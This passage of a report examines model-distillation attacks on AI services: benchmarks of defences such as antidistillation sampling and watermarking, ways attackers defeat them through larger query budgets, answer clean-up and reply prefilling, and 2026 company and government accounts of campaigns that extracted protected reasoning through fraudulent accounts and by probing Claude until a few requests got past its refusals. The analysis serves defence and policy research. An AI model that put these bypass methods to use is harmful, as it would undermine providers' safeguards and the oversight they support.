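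The researchers tested this on mathematics and programming problems. The service's model wrote nine rewordings of each problem and answered all ten versions, and a smaller model trained on the answers. In the LADS runs, versions in the same group shared random numbers 70 per cent of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping:

| Test | Copy before training | Independent answers | Linked answers | Share of the gain lost |
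|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (competition mathematics), Llama | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the paper's discussion, the two GSM8K gains under LADS are 11.2 and 35.1 points, but in its table they are 19.1 and 36.4. With either set of figures, the defence slowed the copying but did not stop it, and most of the copies kept more than 60 per cent of their gain.

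In the image experiments, the defence depended heavily on correct grouping. The researchers measured how far each copy's pictures were from real photographs, using a standard distance where lower is better. With perfect grouping and fully shared random numbers, the distance for a copy of the larger generator rose from 8.5 to 29.8. When the service grouped 70 per cent of queries correctly and shared 70 per cent of the randomness, it rose only to 9.2.

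An attacker who works out the groups can send similar questions from one account, which always gets independent answers, or reword them so that they fall into different groups. Someone copying a model's general abilities spreads queries over many groups anyway. The scheme can also affect honest users. The researchers note that academics who run the same evaluation from many accounts would see less variety. Pupils asking for a first poem on the same theme could also receive very similar poems. The scheme does not protect an ordinary classifier, which returns the same scores every time and so has no randomness to share.

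### Ten defences against the same attackers

The inventors of each of these defences designed its tests themselves. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tests ten defences for language models under the same conditions. It compares six attacks but tests defences that alter answers against only three: SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, which trains the copy to prefer the service's answers to its own. Each attacker sent 1,000 queries to a model with 72 billion parameters and trained a copy with seven billion.

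Three of the defences try to make the answers poor training material. Antidistillation sampling, which is unrelated to LADS, steers the model towards words that should make a student model worse. DOGe adjusts the model's output with the same aim, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six public tests:

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
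|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS changed the copy's score by more than about one point, and in two cases the copy improved. The test may be a poor one, because the attacks seem to have taught the copies little of what it measures. In a separate experiment on another pair of models, the SeqKD copy scored 60.70 per cent after 100 queries, 61.10 after 1,000 and 60.54 after 10,000. Its accuracy probably came mostly from the public model it started as, which no defence can remove. The copies' text also bore little resemblance to the service's. On a scale where unrelated texts score around zero, the undefended SeqKD copy scored −0.019.

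Three other defences hide a statistical signal in the service's text so that the owner can later prove where a copy came from, but they do not prevent copying. The signals did not reliably carry over to the copies. One detector, Radioactivity, put the odds of its result arising by chance at about one in 40 million for a QEDKS copy trained on marked text, and at almost exactly the same for a copy trained on unmarked text. It would therefore have wrongly flagged a model trained without the signal. A fourth method, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers to test questions with the service's. Two of the three real copies scored below all four unrelated models.

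Attackers can also try to remove a signal by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back before training. This weakened the Radioactivity signal, but translation also cut the copy's accuracy from 58.05 to 48.62 per cent.

### Stating which attacker a defence must stop

Libon and colleagues argued in June 2026 that such a defence can only be judged against a specified attacker. They ask defenders to state the attacker's query budget, the data budget (how many distinct prompts the attacker has) and the interface, meaning everything a customer can send, everything the service returns and any processing in between. They don't count work on the attacker's own computers, because the provider can't control it.

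Libon and colleagues use antidistillation sampling as their example. In the original tests, it cut the copy's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the service's own by about 20 per cent. The attacker in those tests sent each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once and trained the copy on whatever answers came back. Libon and colleagues kept the same models and problems but changed the attacker step by step.

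The attacker first deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tends to produce, which recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries. Asking again whenever an answer was wrong added little when the total number of queries stayed the same, but with twice as many queries as problems, copies recovered almost fully at the defence's three mildest settings. Finally, the attacker used an option on some services that lets customers write the start of the model's reply. Starting every reply with "First" added about five points, and with a larger query budget the copies recovered almost completely at every setting where the service kept at least 70 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek offers this option, and Anthropic removed it from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

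Libon and colleagues suggest basing the attacker's query budget on the harm to honest customers, which would answer a defender's possible objection that allowing twice the queries is arbitrary. If the altered service solves a problem 70 per cent of the time on each try, a customer who needs a correct answer will send about 1.43 queries per problem on average, so an attacker with 5,231 problems should be allowed about 7,500. The more a defence degrades the service's answers, the more queries honest customers need, and the more the attacker should be allowed. At the defence's stronger settings, the extra queries alone restored almost all of the copies' accuracy.

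They draw three rules from the case. Budgets should reflect what an attacker could afford compared with the next best option, such as training a model from scratch, rather than the size of a public test set. The interface should match the service that will use the defence, and the provider should test again whenever the interface changes. A paper that proposes a defence should report results for several attackers. Concurrent work by Youssef Allouah and colleagues supports the last rule. Their student model gave more weight to the answers it could learn most from, and defences of this kind protected against it much less than earlier tests had suggested.

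The same rules change how Caliber's results should be interpreted. Its noise lowered the scores of the copied picture models by about ten points when the attacker had as many queries as pictures, but by almost nothing when the attacker had 16 times as many queries and the server drew new noise each time. A provider that fixes the noise for each input has changed the interface, and the protection then depends on how many near-duplicates an attacker can make. For pictures, an attacker can make a great many. The three defences in the benchmark that try to spoil training were tested against attackers who sent 1,000 queries and did not clean up the answers. Those attackers are close to the weakest in Libon and colleagues' scheme, and the largest loss any of them suffered was 3.5 points.

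## What companies and governments report about real extraction campaigns

Public evidence of real extraction campaigns concerns large language models, and most of it comes from the companies that own them. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google complained that rivals, mostly Chinese laboratories, were training models on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. None of their reports describes an attack on an ordinary cloud classifier, such as a fraud detector or an image labeller, but such attacks may still happen. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 900 queries, which a provider whose customers send millions of images a month would probably not notice. Copying a language model's abilities takes far more text, so those campaigns are easier to detect.

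For this kind of distillation, the most useful text is often the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. OpenAI and Anthropic normally show customers only a summary and protect the full text. Much of the 2026 dispute is about attempts to obtain it.

### The reported campaigns

Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* traces the accusations back to January 2025, when David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made one. In February 2026 the companies began to give numbers. Google reported a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI warned US lawmakers about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, according to Computer Weekly.

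*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, gave the most detailed count that month. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. Each exchange is one query and the model's reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, aimed at a wider range of skills, including data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, many of them designed to draw out reasoning or to have Claude grade answers.

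The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, recounts. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories and gave counts for five of them. The last column divides each count by the length of the period:

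| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The exchange counts do not measure how many training examples the laboratories collected. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its three million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model got Claude's answers, and the laboratories kept some of the transcripts for training. Moonshot relayed almost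 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period.

The other two laboratories needed few queries of their own. Anthropic reports that SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models so that it could collect the customers' conversations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller campaign aimed only at protected reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, then saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it shut the campaign down, OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users. The attackers had found a way to make the model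 restate, in one conversation, protected reasoning from another, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using much the same method on Claude.

The companies' figures also show how little an individual account needs to do:

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
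| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Suspicious prompts to OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, like DatumBox's, would hardly have slowed any of these campaigns unless a few accounts sent far more than the average. Accounts in the second row averaged about 26 queries a day, fewer than many people send in an afternoon of programming.

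### Attribution and denials

Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its published product plans. Anthropic's post describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders cannot check it.

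OpenAI offered less evidence for its accusation. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity and acknowledged that it did not know whether the rest was related. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic accused Moonshot of a similar attack in the same month, which strengthens the case. But the two accusations may not be independent, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and OpenAI passed information about its incident to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

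The US government has backed the companies' claims. In April 2026 a White House memo alleged that China was running an industrial-scale campaign through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as ASIS International reported. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory alleging that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

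Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, and a wrong end date would explain the models released after mid-2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. They also write that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report, however, mentions only one distillation case involving models of that class and describes Zhipu as having tried to target Fable and given up. These discrepancies don't disprove the campaigns, but they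 are a reason not to treat the advisory as precise evidence about which data went into which model.

The main public answer seems to have come from China's government rather than the accused companies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment but published Johnson's article without one. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that on 9 September a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

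Part of this reply does not address the accusation, because Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate method. They object to doing it covertly, through false accounts and against the terms of service. Chen and Li's complaint that the advisory gives no evidence is stronger. But if a provider published all its evidence, attackers would learn how it recognised them, so outsiders will probably never see most of it.

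### Volume and skills, or carefully chosen queries

The reports mostly describe high-volume querying. Anthropic's typical example is a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless alone but arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The attackers chose which abilities to copy, such as coding, tool use or reasoning, and then collected as much output as they could. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, a change prompted by the release rather than by the content of earlier answers.

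The reports describe attackers who adapt their queries, but nothing resembling an attacker who picks the prompts on which a copy is least certain, as active learning would. In one case, a laboratory sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Earlier answers guided later queries, but the laboratory was looking for a way past a safeguard and didn't need to know which answers would teach its model most. The US agencies also describe attackers who check the quality of answers to see whether a provider has begun to spoil them.

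Grading comes closer to active learning. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric, which made Claude a reward model, the part of reinforcement learning that scores a model's outputs. If the answers came from the model in training, each query depended on what that model had learned from earlier grades, and DeepSeek would have been directing its queries at the model's current mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report where the answers came from, or whether DeepSeek concentrated on the tasks where the grades taught its model most.

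The sources of the prompts fit the laboratory evidence better. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed Claude their own users' conversations. Shafran and colleagues found that the quality of a copy depends more on having data similar to the target's than on how the attacker selects queries, and a company with millions of users has a large supply of realistic requests. Real requests are also hard to detect by their content. The detectors Liu and colleagues tested caught invented prompts but missed natural ones.

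The attackers in these campaigns also have different aims from researchers. An attacker who wants a language model's skills has little need for fidelity. The companies describe no attempts to calculate a model's parameters, as researchers did with the last layer of two OpenAI models. The query budget also matters less, because an AI laboratory that buys transcripts, or resells access and records what its customers send, can collect data without choosing or paying for the queries. Uren reports that the Chinese market in unauthorised access serves students, programmers and hobbyists at prices 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones, partly because resellers also sell their customers' logs to model makers.

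### What the defences achieved

Anthropic published the best-known figure on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that "early evidence" suggests distillers harvest around 90 to 99 per cent less data. The measure is narrower than the word "data" suggests. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

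The figure therefore covers only hidden reasoning, and presumably only what was taken by accounts that Anthropic has identified as distillers. It leaves out ordinary answers and summaries, which an attacker can still train on. It also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic has not spotted, so if the new defences drove some of them into better hiding, the true fall is smaller than the measured one. The figure doesn't include transcripts that laboratories already hold or buy from resellers, or traffic that has moved to other companies. Zhipu's staff switched from Fable to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

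A 90 per cent cut, if it applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would still leave about 15 million over three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic's research found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

The defences work in layers, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

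- API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation when they use Anthropic's newest models. Attackers had used such edits to get at protected reasoning.
- A classifier in two stages blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most precise safeguards block.

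Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. This makes its concern about distillation more credible, since a company that thought it harmless would have accepted the traffic.

Even at a low false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a customer who sends a million honest requests could have up to 1,000 blocked, and would pay for them. Anthropic can measure such a rate on a vast amount of real traffic, which academic tests of detectors lack. The agencies recommend a riskier defence, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it. In laboratory tests of image classifiers that returned altered scores, the service lost more accuracy than the copies did.

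OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal test in which attackers try to extract protected reasoning. Their success rate was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Six AI models played the attackers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same post.

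The test shows that the newer model resists the attacks OpenAI tried. It doesn't measure how much data real campaigns obtained, and an average success rate can mislead when attackers adapt. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, an attacker who tried 12,000 different approaches, as the laboratory did with Claude, would find about 24 that worked if the rate held for all of them. The attacker could then reuse those until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's other safeguards, such as filters that scan the model's output for leaked reasoning, would have to stop the attacks that got past the model.

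OpenAI also reports banning between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week in coordinated networks, according to 新智元. This count is a better measure of OpenAI's enforcement effort than of its effect on attackers. Just Security notes that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, so a high weekly count may partly reflect how easily attackers can open new ones. Uren doubts that governments will do much better, because the unauthorised market has many paying customers besides the laboratories, and the logs used for distillation are a by-product of that market. He notes that in June the US government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

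Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei, a software developer, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. A summary may leave out the early sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions.

### What the data added to the copied models

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of the accused laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It used the claim to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported. The agencies go further, calling distillation the core of Chinese AI development. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that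 the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The companies' controlled experiments are more informative. Anthropic trained models on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model trained on full reasoning solved 80.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 71.8 per cent for the model trained on summaries. OpenAI made the same comparison on coding and security work and also found that exact reasoning was better. These results explain why attackers want the hidden reasoning and why the companies protect it.

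These tests show less about how much a campaign gains overall. The results don't include a score for Anthropic's student model before distillation, so the 8.6-point difference shows only what full reasoning adds to summaries. If the student already scored 65 per cent, summaries alone would have provided almost half of the total gain. If it started at 30, they would have provided more than four-fifths, and a distiller who lost access to the reasoning would keep most of the benefit. The students also learned from data that the model's owner had prepared, whereas a real attacker has to work with whatever gets past the safeguards.

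The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how good the copy is. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in answers did not improve a copy, though a laboratory teaching a large model to do long programming tasks may gain more from volume. A laboratory may also discard much of what it collects.

To settle the matter, someone would have to train one of the Chinese models twice, with and without the disputed data, and compare the results. Only the laboratory that built the model has the data, training method and computing power to do that. An outsider can compare a suspect model's answers with those of the supposed source, but the answers may be similar because both models learned from the same public text. Hidden signals in a service's text have also proved an unreliable test.
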